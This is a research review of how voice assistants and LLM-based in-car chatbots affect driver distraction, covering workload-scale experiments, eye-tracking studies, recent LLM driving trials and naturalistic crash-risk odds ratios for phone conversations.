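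To record glances, researchers film the driver's face and mark, frame by frame, whether the driver is looking at the road, the mirrors or the dashboard. Lee, Roberts and colleagues (2017) note in *Does order matter?* that crash risk rises with the length of glances away from the road. The video can't show whether drivers take in what is in front of them. In an earlier experiment that Strayer and colleagues describe, drivers were more than twice as likely to recognise objects they had passed if they had not been talking on a hands-free phone. The difference remained when they had looked at the objects for equally long.

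The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate on 21-point scales how mentally demanding, physically demanding and rushed the task was, how well they did, how hard they worked, and how frustrated they felt. The questionnaire is cheap and detects differences that the other instruments miss, but it can't detect an impairment that the driver didn't notice. It also records annoyance along with effort, although an annoying system isn't necessarily distracting.

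Researchers use a task called OSPAN, short for operation span, to create a very high mental workload. A voice asks whether 3 divided by 1, minus 1, equals 2. The driver answers, hears the word "cat", judges another sum, hears "box", and must then repeat the words in order. OSPAN marks the top of a workload scale that starts at driving with no added task, so researchers can measure where something like a phone call falls.

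No single instrument measures everything, and the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has come to a similar view. Its *Vehicle voice control interface performance evaluation final report* found, in laboratory tests of a simulated voice system, that both a vibrating detection response task (DRT) and glance measures may be suitable for evaluating such systems.

### How three experiments became one scale

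The University of Utah studies are the best-known attempt to combine these instruments. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motor clubs support, published them from 2013. In the first, Strayer and colleagues tested 38 people at a desk, 32 in a driving simulator and 32 in a real car on a 2.75-mile loop through a residential part of Salt Lake City. On the road, an experimenter sat in the passenger seat with a second brake.

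Each participant completed eight conditions of about ten minutes each: driving with no added task (or, at the desk, just looking at a screen), listening to the radio, listening to an audiobook, talking to a passenger, talking on a hand-held phone, talking on a hands-free phone, handling messages through a speech-to-text system, and OSPAN. They did the DRT throughout and filled in the NASA-TLX after each condition. Electrodes recorded the brain's response to the DRT light. In the simulator, participants followed a car that braked at irregular intervals, and the researchers measured how quickly they braked and their following distance. On the real road, coders counted how often drivers looked both ways at junctions and crossings.

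These measurements come in milliseconds, metres, microvolts and questionnaire points, so Strayer and colleagues first converted each to standard units, in which 0 is the average over all conditions and 1 is one standard deviation. They averaged the results within four groups (driving, DRT, self-ratings and brain activity) and gave the groups equal weight. Finally, they stretched the result so that plain driving scored 1 and OSPAN scored 5:

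score = 1 + 4 × (task − plain driving) / (OSPAN − plain driving).

The group averages below are calculated from the results that Strayer and colleagues published for each measure, and higher numbers mean more distraction. Plain driving averaged −0.38, the messaging system 0.19 and OSPAN 0.73, which gives the messaging system a score of 3.06.

| Activity | Driving | DRT | Self-ratings | Brain activity | Score |
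|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain driving | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.49 | −0.36 | 1.00 |
| Radio | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.26 | 1.21 |
| Audiobook | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.20 | 1.75 |
| Hands-free call | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 2.27 |
| Passenger | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 2.33 |
| Hand-held call | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 2.45 |
| Speech-to-text | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 3.06 |
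| OSPAN | 0.54 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 5.00 |

The messaging result surprised people because the system never misheard anyone. An experimenter secretly listened and operated it by hand, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". The driver didn't have to look at a screen, touch anything or correct a garbled message. Yet the system's mental workload score was clearly higher than a phone call's, in what Strayer and colleagues call category 3. They concluded that keeping the eyes on the road and the hands on the wheel does not make talking to a car safe.

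Part of the explanation is probably that the driver had more to do. In a phone call, each person helps keep the conversation going. With the messaging system, the driver had to remember five commands (repeat, reply, forward, delete and next message), and if they used the wrong words, the program waited. They also had to understand each message and think of an answer.

In the table, nearly half of the difference between the messaging system and a hands-free call comes from the drivers' own ratings, about a third from how they drove, and less than a tenth from the DRT. Drivers pressed the switch slightly faster while handling messages than while talking to a passenger. The effect on driving is more worrying than this suggests, because drivers using the messaging system braked later and scanned less at junctions. But the driving column also counts a longer following distance as a sign of distraction,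 even though it gives the driver more room to stop. In a separate analysis, Strayer and colleagues held following distance constant and found that braking still slowed as workload increased.

The passenger's score also needs careful interpretation, because the passenger in this experiment was a researcher who could not see the DRT light and so could not help with it. In an earlier study at Utah, passengers were free to point out hazards and turnings, and drivers talking to them found their exit as reliably as drivers who were silent. Half of those talking on a hands-free phone missed it. A voice assistant that has no information about the traffic is more like someone on the phone than a passenger, since it can't stop talking when a lorry pulls out.

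### Siri and the cost of being misunderstood

The second study, *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile II* (Strayer, Turrill and colleagues, 2014), examined what makes talking to a machine demanding. It used the same three settings, with 45 people at the desk, 41 in the simulator and 40 on the road.

Strayer and colleagues first split the messaging task, so that drivers only listened to messages in some sessions and also composed replies in others. The messages came in either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one. Listening alone scored 2.18, about the same as a phone call, and replying raised the score to 3.08. The type of voice made no systematic difference. Earlier experiments had found synthetic speech harder to follow, and the researchers think it had since improved enough to remove the problem. Making an assistant sound more human is therefore unlikely to make it less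 distracting by making its speech easier to follow.

Short commands such as "turn the air conditioning on low" scored only 1.88. They came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers spent most of that session just driving.

Another comparison isolated the effect of poor speech recognition. Drivers used a spoken menu to find places such as a petrol station or a bank, once with perfect recognition and once with a version that made random mistakes, on average about eight over nine minutes. The mistakes raised the score from 2.83 to 3.67. Based on the published averages, about two-thirds of that increase came from the self-ratings, among which frustration rose most. Drivers' braking in the simulator hardly changed. The experiment clearly shows that drivers find recognition mistakes unpleasant, but it gives much weaker evidence that the mistakes make them drive worse.

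Siri scored 4.15, the highest result except for OSPAN. The drivers used an iPhone 5 to send messages, update Facebook or Twitter and change calendar appointments. They wore a collar microphone, and when they said "Hello Siri" a researcher pressed the button for them, so they never had to touch or look at the phone. Siri gave different responses to what seemed to be the same command and sometimes needed exact phrases. If it got a message wrong, drivers had to start again. It occasionally called the wrong person, and its jokes irritated some drivers.

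Two drivers crashed in the simulator while using Siri, and the only other crash in the study happened with the spoken menus. This is weak evidence against Siri, because with so few crashes, chance could easily explain which condition they fell in. On average, drivers braked in response to the car in front about as quickly with Siri as when answering messages in the synthetic voice, and more quickly than with either menu. But Siri slowed responses to the DRT light more than any other task did.

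Siri's score of 4.15 is also less exact than it looks. Strayer and colleagues did not repeat OSPAN in this study, but carried the scale over from 2013 using the two conditions the studies shared, plain driving and synthetic-voice messaging. Siri's score lies well above both, so it depends on extrapolating beyond the range they could check.

### Ten cars, older drivers and a week of practice

Most participants in the earlier studies were students in their twenties, who used each system for only a few minutes. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2015) therefore recruited 257 drivers aged 21 to 70 for *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* and gave each of them one of ten new cars. On the first day, the drivers called contacts, dialled numbers and tuned the radio by voice while driving a quiet suburban loop with a 25 mph speed limit. They then took the car home for five days to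 practise and came back for another test.

The average score was 3.34, and scores ranged from 2.37 for the Chevrolet Equinox to 4.57 for the Mazda 6. Systems scored lower when drivers found them simple and could finish tasks quickly. These scores are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because each gave equal weight to the DRT and the NASA-TLX and included no measure of driving. The researchers also counted only the moments when the driver was using the system.

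That last change helps explain why scores were lower in a companion study of six slightly older cars, which averaged over the whole drive. Strayer and colleagues report that Toyota's system did best in that study, at 1.70, and Chevrolet's MyLink did worst, at 3.70. In the ten-car study, a Chevrolet with MyLink did best, ahead of the Toyota. A different Chevrolet, the Malibu, scored 3.39 with a system of the same name. Drivers had more trouble getting the Malibu to recognize what they said, possibly because of cabin noise and the microphone's position. A score evidently applies to a particular car in a particular year, and readers can infer little from it about a brand or about voice systems in general.

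The oldest drivers (54 to 70) responded to the DRT light 18.2% more slowly than the youngest (21 to 34) when they were only driving, and 29.7% more slowly when they were using the voice system. They also missed more lights. This matters partly because people aged 55 to 64 were the most frequent buyers of new cars in the United States. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands of In-Vehicle Information* describes a later test of six 2018 cars, in which older drivers were again slower to respond.

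Practice only partly reduced the delay in drivers' reactions. Video from the cars showed that drivers used the voice system about 22 times on average during the five days. Their reactions while using it became 9% faster, compared with 3.5% in plain driving, but they still took 41.8% longer to respond than when just driving. Systems that were hard on the first day were still hard at the end. Strayer and colleagues argue that more practice would bring little further improvement, because people usually learn fastest at the start. But 22 attempts are not many, and the study can't show whether somebody who uses the same assistant every day for a year would do better.

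### The cost after the conversation ends

The researchers had expected drivers to return to normal as soon as they finished with the voice system. They did not. Strayer and colleagues sorted the DRT responses by how long ago the last task had ended, in steps of three seconds, and found that drivers remained slow for some time:

| Time since the task ended | Workload category, from DRT reaction time alone |
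|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5 |
| 6 seconds | 4 |
| 9 seconds | 3 |
| 15 seconds | 2 |
| More than 27 seconds | 1 |

Reaction time falls steeply at first and then more slowly, by about 12% each time the interval doubles. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels roughly 300 metres in 27 seconds.

Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers need this time to work out again what is happening around them. Someone who has been dictating a message may not know that a car has moved up on the left, and finding out takes several looks. The impairment was greatest just after a task and then faded. Waiting for the next instruction, which drivers knew was coming, may have partly distracted them, but it would not explain this pattern.

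This finding weakens two common precautions for using voice assistants. A driver who talks to the assistant only at red lights may still be slow when the light turns green, and a driver who stops talking on seeing trouble ahead does not regain full attention at once. For the same reason, an assistant designed to go quiet at difficult moments would have to do so well in advance.

The figures come from a single study, which used quiet roads and one kind of measurement. A category 5 score here means only that drivers responded to a light as slowly as they did during OSPAN, not that they were as likely to miss a child in the road.

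### Voice systems also draw the eyes

The Utah team designed most of its early tests so that the driver had nothing to look at. Real products usually have a screen, and people look at it. In the ten-car study, drivers using the voice system looked more at the dashboard and less at the road and mirrors, although all they had to do by hand was press a button on the steering wheel. During OSPAN, which gave them nothing to look at, drivers instead stared straight ahead and neglected the mirrors. Measuring only the time they spent looking forward would have made OSPAN seem to improve their driving.

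The AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied this more closely in *Multi-modal assessment of on-road demand of voice and manual phone calling* (Mehler, Kidd and colleagues, 2016). Eighty people drove either a Chevrolet Equinox or a Volvo XC60 while making phone calls by voice and by hand and entering addresses by voice. In both cars, drivers looked away from the road less when calling by voice than by hand. But neither voice system removed the need to look away, and Mehler and colleagues conclude that nearly all such systems are "multi-modal", meaning they place demands on the eyes and hands as well as the ears and voice.

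The design of the Volvo system shows how this happens. *Multi-modal demands of a smartphone used to place calls and enter addresses* (2016), which covers the same two cars and a Samsung phone, describes the steps. The driver pressed a button, asked to call a contact and said the name. The car then listed possible matches on the screen, and the driver had to read the list and say a line number. In the Chevrolet, "call Mary Sanders" was enough. The single command kept the driver's eyes on the road for longer, but when drivers entered whole addresses this way, the Chevrolet got them wrong much more often than the Volvo did. The Volvo's menus took longer and drew more glances, but usually led to the right address.

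Reagan, Kidd and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of age, interface modality, and system design on drivers' attentional demand*, also report that systems with a single command keep drivers' attention on the road better than those with several. They add that a long command may be difficult for older drivers. Designers therefore have to choose between asking the driver to say a lot at once and asking them to look and speak several times.

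The Utah team warned about voice systems and the AgeLab found that they helped, but both can be right because they were mostly making different comparisons. The Utah team compared talking to a car with plain driving or a phone call, while the AgeLab compared it with doing the same thing by hand. The evidence on mental effort is mixed. According to *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems*, a later paper from the Utah group, the AgeLab's drivers rated the voice systems as more demanding than the manual ones, even though they looked away less. Several other studies had found the opposite.

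Funding may have influenced which questions each group asked. The motor clubs' foundation paid for the Utah reports, and *Assessing Attentional Focus with Modern Multi-Modal Driver Vehicle Interfaces* (Reimer, 2014) lists a Toyota research centre and the insurers' institute among the sponsors of the AgeLab's work. But there is no sign that either group's measurements are wrong, and where their work overlaps, both found that drivers look at the screens of voice systems.

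### Which results still apply

All these systems are about a decade old, and speech recognition has improved greatly since then. The AgeLab researchers had to drop three people because the phone, the Chevrolet or both could not understand their voices. Faults of this kind probably explain much of Siri's score of 4.15 and the unreliable menu's score of 3.67. They must also have contributed to the average of 3.34 for the ten cars, though nobody has worked out how much. Quoting any of these figures as the workload of a current assistant would be a mistake.

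Other results came from systems that an experimenter operated by hand and that never misheard, so better speech recognition does not make them out of date. These are the scores of 2.18 for listening to messages, about 3.1 for replying to them and 2.83 for the reliable menu, and the finding that a human voice was no easier than a synthetic one. It is less clear whether better recognition would change the distraction that lingered after a task ended. Strayer and colleagues measured it only with real and often clumsy systems, but their explanation, that drivers have to catch up with the traffic, would apply to any absorbing conversation.

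In 2014, Strayer and colleagues thought it unlikely that assistants like Siri would ever score below 3, because a messaging system with perfect recognition scored about that. This may be too pessimistic, because the messaging system required fixed commands, while a chatbot that understands ordinary speech may be more like a hands-free call, which scored 2.27. But people ask chatbots for more complicated things than they ask of a car radio, and following a long explanation of a mortgage could take more thought than chatting with a friend. Experiments with drivers who talk to language models are a better guide than either comparison.

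### Objections to the experiments

One complaint about these experiments is that the drivers did not choose when to talk. In the ten-car study, a researcher told them to start each task at a set point on the route. Ordinary drivers can wait for a clear stretch of road or give up when traffic gets heavy, and if they choose well, the experiments exaggerate the danger. But the conditions were also unusually gentle, because the drivers had clean records, knew the route, and had a researcher with them who was responsible for their safety. In the AgeLab study, the researchers excluded five people for driving unsafely and four who had difficulty learning the tasks, although these are the people one would most want to know about.

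The scores also measure how demanding a task is at a given moment, not how long it lasts. Strayer and colleagues acknowledge that the total burden depends on both. Retuning a radio, with a score of 4, might take 20 seconds, whereas a conversation with a chatbot, with a score of 2.3, could last a whole commute. Ranking the two by score alone would be misleading about which exposes the driver to more risk.

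A more basic problem is that the scale combines indirect measures using weights the researchers chose. Equal weights are reasonable, but no evidence requires them, and different weights would change some of the results. If only the DRT had counted in 2013, the messaging system would have scored about 2.9 and a conversation with a passenger about 2.8, which is almost the same. The top of the scale is also arbitrary. If the anchor had been a harder task than OSPAN, every score between 1 and 5 would have been lower.

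Most importantly, none of the studies could measure real crashes. Strayer and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how their scale relates to crash risk, though they consider it reasonable to assume that risk rises with workload. That assumption is sensible for a driver who is otherwise alert, but less safe for one who is bored or half asleep, because a conversation may add some attention as well as take some away. A few studies of recordings of ordinary drivers lend this possibility some support. They found that talking on a phone did not raise the risk of a crash or near-crash, and may even have lowered it.

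## Experiments on drivers who talk to large language models

The voice systems in the Utah and AgeLab experiments predate large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Researchers have since begun testing these models with drivers on public roads, in simulators and on a test track.

### Gemini Live on public roads

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Live, Google's spoken conversation system, with people driving a Chevrolet Trailblazer around Bowie, Maryland. They wanted 24 drivers, evenly divided by sex and across four age groups from 18 to 60. They recruited 32 and excluded six for problems such as driving ability, stopping early and equipment failure, which leaves 26. They do not explain what happened to the other two. All the drivers already used a voice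 assistant at least three times a week. The route avoided highways, had a top speed limit of 45 mph and took about 72 minutes, and the team started the drives when traffic was light.

Each driver did five tasks. The baseline was five minutes of following Google Maps on the car's screen with spoken directions off. The map stayed on during the other tasks. In the hands-free call, drivers talked for about a minute and a half to an experimenter elsewhere. A "single-turn" exchange with Gemini was one question and one answer, and took 35 seconds on average. A "multi-turn" conversation had at least two rounds and lasted just over two minutes on average. Drivers could choose the topic and had to tap the screen twice to start. The last task was OSPAN, the arithmetic and memory test that marks the top of the Utah scale.

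Throughout, drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and did the tactile version of the detection response task (DRT), with a vibrating device on their collarbone.

| Task | Vibrations missed | Average look at the screen | Average look at the road | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s | 13.2 s |
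| Gemini, single-turn | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini, multi-turn | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s | 10.1 s |
| OSPAN | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s | 13.3 s |

Drivers missed about 50% more vibrations when they talked to Gemini than when they only followed the map, and nearly the same number as on a phone call. Applying the Utah formula to these miss rates gives a score of 3.4 for the call and the multi-turn conversation, and 3.7 for single questions. These scores are not directly comparable with the Utah team's, which combined several kinds of measure, but they show that talking to Gemini raised drivers' miss rate well over half of the way from its level when following a map to its level during OSPAN.

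Conversations did not become more demanding as they went on. Monk and colleagues found no upward trend in misses or reaction times over as many as 14 turns or six minutes. They had too little data to draw conclusions about longer conversations, such as one that lasts a whole commute.

### Whether the results support "safe deployment"

Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the "safe deployment" of assistants like Gemini Live in cars. They reason that talking to Gemini demands no more attention than a hands-free call, and that hands-free calls have not raised crash risk in recordings of ordinary drivers.

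The comparison with a call relies mostly on the DRT, which did not work very well in this car. Drivers missed more than a quarter of the vibrations even when they were only following a map. Some may have ignored the device, or not felt it because they could wear it over clothing. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that with misses above 20% in every task, reaction times alone cannot show which task was harder. Differences between the tasks explained only 6.5% of the variation in misses, while differences between drivers explained about four times as much. Monk and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the DRT separates easy tasks from very hard ones but is poor at ranking those in between, such as phone calls and chatbot conversations. Loew, Forster and colleagues complain more broadly, in *Does it deliver what it promises?*, that researchers lack standard, unambiguous methods for measuring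 the mental distraction that speech systems cause.

The instrument is so noisy that finding no difference between two tasks is weak evidence that they are equal. Going by the published figures, the true miss rate for single questions could be anywhere from about four percentage points lower than for a call to about seven points higher.

Monk and colleagues' claim that OSPAN was more demanding than both kinds of Gemini conversation has a similar weakness. The difference in misses was statistically significant for multi-turn conversation, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. It was not quite significant for single questions, though a larger study might well confirm it. Reaction times during the call and both kinds of Gemini conversation did not differ significantly from those during OSPAN.

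Monk and colleagues suggest that phone calls have not raised crash risk because drivers slow down, leave a larger gap or stop talking when the road gets difficult. If they are right, a workload test can't show whether drivers would manage a chatbot equally well, even if it finds that Gemini and a phone call are equally demanding. Drivers in this study had little chance to manage the tasks themselves, because an experimenter told them when to start each one. The experimenter also paused the tasks when a student driver stopped suddenly in front of the car.

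To manage a conversation, a driver must also notice that it is taking attention. The median rating for mental effort was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, for the map, the phone call and Gemini, despite the large difference in misses. Drivers rated only OSPAN as hard, with a median of 4.5. Monk and colleagues say the ratings closely tracked the objective measures, but drivers evidently did not notice the load that a conversation added. When the researchers later asked them directly whether Gemini took the same effort as a call, 11 disagreed, and six of those said it took more.

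The study did not measure steering, speed or braking. Its rules also allowed the team to substitute practice trials for trials that included a driving mistake, such as a missed turn, or unusually difficult traffic. That makes the comparison between tasks cleaner, but it could remove the moments when distraction did harm.

Two of the five authors work at Google, which funded the study, helped conceive it and took part in the decision to submit it for publication. According to Exponent, the consulting firm that employs the other three, the drivers used a version of Gemini designed to encourage long conversations. There is no sign that Google's role distorted the measurements, and the paper reports figures that weaken its conclusion. Still, those figures fall well short of supporting "safe deployment". They make it plausible that talking to Gemini for a few minutes on a quiet road is about as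 distracting as a phone call.

### Where the drivers looked

The eye-tracking results are more favourable to Gemini. In every task, the average glance at the screen lasted well under two seconds, the limit in US guidelines.

The US government's guidelines also require at least 85% of participants to average less than 12 seconds of total time looking away from the road per task. Single questions to Gemini met this criterion. Multi-turn conversations did not, although their overall average was 10.1 seconds. They did meet the car industry's looser limit of 20 seconds.

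This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the government wrote the 12-second limit for tasks people do by hand and eye, and any activity that goes on long enough will exceed it. For example, following the map for five minutes took 16.5 seconds of looking. The totals for Gemini also include looks at the map, because the two shared a screen.

Monk and colleagues argue that total time matters less if drivers look at the road for long enough between glances at the screen. They cite research that six seconds is enough for drivers to regain awareness of the traffic. Drivers averaged 7.4 seconds between glances during multi-turn conversations, but only 3.9 seconds when asking single questions. Monk and colleagues mention that single questions fell below the six-second threshold, yet conclude that none of the five tasks required drivers to look at the screen a worrying amount.

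Much of the distraction probably came from tapping the screen to start and stop Gemini. A driver who asked a single question spent about 16% of the time looking at the screen, roughly twice the share for a longer conversation, because the taps came within a much shorter period. Short questions are therefore not necessarily safer. The chatbots in CarPlay, which have no wake word, may well distract drivers in the same way.

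A long look at the road is not always a good sign either. The longest came during OSPAN, the task that had made the Utah drivers neglect their mirrors. The coders in this study recorded only whether drivers were looking at the screen, so they would apparently have counted a glance at a shop window as looking at the road.

### Steadier driving in a simulator

Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) measured the driving itself in *ChatGPT on the Road* and found that it improved. Forty people, average age 24, each took three drives of about 15 minutes in a moving simulator. They only had to go straight ahead, but each drive included four incidents, such as a child running into the road or a driver honking behind them.

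On one drive, the drivers had no assistant. On another, a voice sympathised after each incident with a scripted remark, for example about how annoying the honking was. On a third, CARA, an assistant based on ChatGPT, gave the same scripted sympathy, which an operator triggered by hand, but would also talk about anything if the driver said "Hey, CARA". The order of the drives varied from person to person.

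Driving was steadiest with CARA. Drivers' speeding up and slowing down varied about 15% less with CARA than with no assistant, their sideways acceleration 22% less and their position in the lane 16% less. CARA also did better than the scripted voice on all three measures. Bond and colleagues measured many aspects of driving, which makes chance findings more likely, but these differences are too strong for chance to be a likely explanation.

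It is less clear that steadier driving is safer, because, as the Utah team noted, better lane-keeping can itself be a sign of mental distraction. Drivers who sped up and slowed down less could have been calm and planning ahead, or they could have been reacting less to what was happening. Data on reaction times or collisions would help decide between these explanations, but Bond and colleagues report neither and did not use the DRT.

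Their results are compatible with those from the road test. A driver can steer smoothly and still be slow to notice a vibration. The drivers in the simulator also decided for themselves whether and when to talk, and a few never did. They made 251 requests and remarks, or about six per drive, not counting their replies to CARA's expressions of sympathy. Bond and colleagues suggest that drivers may have saved conversation for easy stretches. The idea that CARA calmed them has less support, since they reported equally little negative emotion on all three drives. Novelty may also have affected the results, because none of them had talked to ChatGPT in a car before.

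Bond and colleagues also believe that CARA's humanlike manner helped. An experiment by Dittrich, Ko and Rieger (2025) gives some reason for doubt. According to Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, it showed that a voice assistant's conversational style affects how much it distracts drivers mentally, and that natural conversation is not necessarily safe. Inoshita does not say how large the effect was. The result is plausible, because a natural conversation may be easier to follow but harder to break off.

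### Keeping tired drivers awake

*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation makes drowsy people more alert in a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but may prompt the person to take over. Forty people rode around a test track in Australia for nearly an hour, at up to 50 km/h, with a safety driver beside them. The drive ended with seven three-minute laps with nothing for them to do.

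On the sixth lap, an assistant based on GPT-4 talked to 25 of the 40 participants for two minutes. It asked how alert they felt, what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 rode in silence. Everyone rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh. The two groups were about equally sleepy on the fifth lap. After the conversation, the group that had talked felt significantly less sleepy than before, and less sleepy than the silent group.

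This is good evidence that talking made people feel more awake for a short time. The last rating came only about a minute after the conversation ended, and Cockram and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts. The other group had only silence, so the experiment can't show whether a song or a simple beep would have worked as well. The car prompted everyone to take over on the final lap, but the paper does not report how well they did.

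According to Cockram and colleagues, an earlier simulator experiment by Mahajan and colleagues found that people who had a voice assistant with recorded messages were 39% more likely to take over control successfully. The assistant spoke every three minutes throughout a half-hour drive, so the result may not apply to a single short chat.

There is less evidence on drivers who have to steer while they talk, as most CarPlay users do, than on people in Level 3 cars, who can talk without steering. Bond and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which Atchley, Chan and Gregersen gave drivers a verbal task near the end of an 80-to-90-minute drive. The task improved the tired drivers' lane-keeping and physiological signs of alertness.

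Whether a chat helps therefore seems to depend on how tired the driver already is. In the Australian study, people who had not become sleepy during the drive were more likely to complain of distraction. One person touched the steering wheel when the voice started, apparently mistaking it for a request to take over. Cockram and colleagues suggest using a driver-monitoring system to decide when the assistant should speak. Seeing Machines, which sells such systems, helped pay for the research and employs two of its authors. The suggestion is still sensible, because a tired driver may not think of starting a conversation.

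### Persuading drivers to put things down

Most assistants in these experiments affected driving as a by-product of conversation, but Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Assistant*, built one to change what drivers do. It combined road information with eye-tracking data and used GPT-4 to determine whether a driver needed persuading and what to say. The team based the assistant's rules on interviews with 20 drivers, who disliked frequent interruptions. The rules required it to be brief and colloquial, give no commands and avoid dwelling on bad consequences.

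The experiment used a simulated Level 3 car, and the analysis covered 36 people. While the car drove itself, participants could do side tasks: read posts on a phone, type a message on the car's screen, fetch something from the back seat or drink water. Each person spent 20 minutes with the persuasive assistant and 20 minutes with plain spoken warnings such as "Raining outside". Both drives had four five-minute sections with different levels of danger. The table gives the average number of side tasks per person.

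| Section | Plain warnings | Persuasive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low risk: rain, slippery road | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk: roadworks, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk: evening, heavy traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Persuasion reduced side tasks by 19% overall, so a system with no control over the car can change a driver's behaviour through what it says. But in the most dangerous section, people did nearly twice as many side tasks as with the plain warnings. It would be safer for drivers to do the fewest side tasks where the danger is greatest, and they came much closer to that with the plain warnings. Xiang and colleagues instead present the more even spread under persuasion as a sign of stable attention.

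The experiment does not explain the increase. The rule against dwelling on bad consequences may have made the assistant too gentle when a blunt warning would have worked better. Or people may have relied on it to tell them when to pay attention, and kept using their phones until it did. An average over the whole drive would have hidden the problem, and so would participants' opinions, since they rated the persuasive assistant as more useful than the plain warnings.

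### No test of wrong advice

None of the experiments by Monk, Bond, Cockram, Xiang and their colleagues tested what drivers do when deliberately given wrong advice. The Australian assistant mostly asked questions. Drivers in the road test gave Gemini's answers a median usefulness score of 5 out of 5, but the researchers did not report whether the answers were correct.

In Bond and colleagues' simulator study, drivers made 63 remarks about the drive itself to CARA, a ChatGPT assistant, such as asking about the speed limit, whether to overtake the vehicle ahead and whether to go around some people. CARA had no view of the simulated road. It failed to deal adequately with about 35% of all requests, partly because of speech recognition errors, delays and a lack of access to navigation. Bond and colleagues do not report how many of these failures were wrong answers rather than non-answers, or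 what drivers did next. Even so, 25 of the 39 people who gave a valid first choice preferred driving with CARA to driving with the scripted voice or no assistant.

Inoshita studied errors without drivers, by giving language models incorrect information about a driver's state and asking them to write a short safety message. Mistakes about the driver's emotion harmed the messages most because they changed the main point, whereas mistakes about traffic changed only details. Other language models judged many of the messages' qualities, including whether a driver would find them acceptable. These scores do not measure whether a driver who hears "yes, you can overtake" will check for an oncoming car before pulling out.

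## Crash records from real driving, and why they disagree with the experiments

Experiments can show that talking slows drivers' reactions, but not how often a slow reaction ends in a crash. To find that out, researchers use recordings of what drivers were doing just before they crashed. The talking in these recordings is mostly phone calls, because the recordings predate chatbots that could hold a conversation in a car. They are still relevant to chatbots because the case for Gemini Live's "safe deployment" rested partly on the finding that phone calls had not raised crash risk.

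### How a naturalistic driving study works

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to people's own cars and record their ordinary driving for months. The largest American study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), followed 3,593 drivers at sites in six states between October 2010 and December 2013. According to *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018), software flagged about 700,000 possible events, such as sudden braking or swerving, and trained reviewers checked them on video and confirmed about 1,500 crashes. More than 600 of these were only tyres clipping a kerb or something similar. Of the other 900, 120 were severe, 159 were moderate and 621 were minor, with little or no damage.

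For each crash, the reviewers watch video of the driver's face and hands and record what the driver was doing in a window of about six seconds around the event that set the crash off, such as the car in front braking. They do the same for clips of ordinary driving. An odds ratio then compares the two sets of clips. Here is an example with invented counts:

| | Talking | Not talking |
|---|---|---|
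| Crash clips | 20 | 180 |
| Ordinary clips | 100 | 1,800 |

Before crashes, the odds of talking are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. In ordinary driving they are 100 to 1,800, or 1 to 18. The odds ratio is

(20 / 180) ÷ (100 / 1,800) = 2.

The table can't show how likely a driver is to crash during a call, because it includes every crash but only a small sample of ordinary driving. But a ratio of 2 means crashes happen about twice as often per minute when drivers are talking as when they aren't. Talking is responsible for the difference only if the two kinds of driving are otherwise alike, and most of the disagreement about phone calls is over whether they are.

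Researchers usually publish an odds ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with talking making no difference.

### A doubling of risk

*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) analysed 905 SHRP 2 crashes. It found an odds ratio of 2.2 (1.6 to 3.1) for talking on a hand-held phone, compared with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Dingus calls the crashes "high-severity" in Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), although about two-thirds of them were minor.

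The figure surprised Young, a driving safety consultant, because earlier studies of real driving had mostly put the ratio for phone conversation near or below 1, at least after he corrected some of them. In *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving* (2017), he reconstructed the counts behind the 2.2 from a later version of the database and then changed which clips to include. The table shows his main steps.

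| Clips included | Crashes, talking | Ordinary clips, talking | Crashes, comparison | Ordinary clips, comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All talkers against drivers with no other task | 34 | 626 | 235 | 9,420 | 2.2 (1.5–3.2) |
| Talkers with no other task against drivers with no other task | 16 | 534 | 235 | 9,420 | 1.2 (0.67–2.0) |
| All talkers against everyone not talking | 34 | 626 | 742 | 18,991 | 1.4 (0.95–2.0) |
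| Talkers with no other task and no driving error against drivers with neither | 5 | 487 | 94 | 8,642 | 0.94 (0.30–2.3) |

### Talking while doing something else

Young objects to the 2.2 figure because many of the talkers were also doing something else, while the drivers in the comparison group were not. The figure therefore includes the danger of these other activities. Of the 34 drivers who crashed while talking, 18 (53%) were also doing at least one other thing, such as adjusting a device in the car, compared with 15% of the talkers in ordinary clips.

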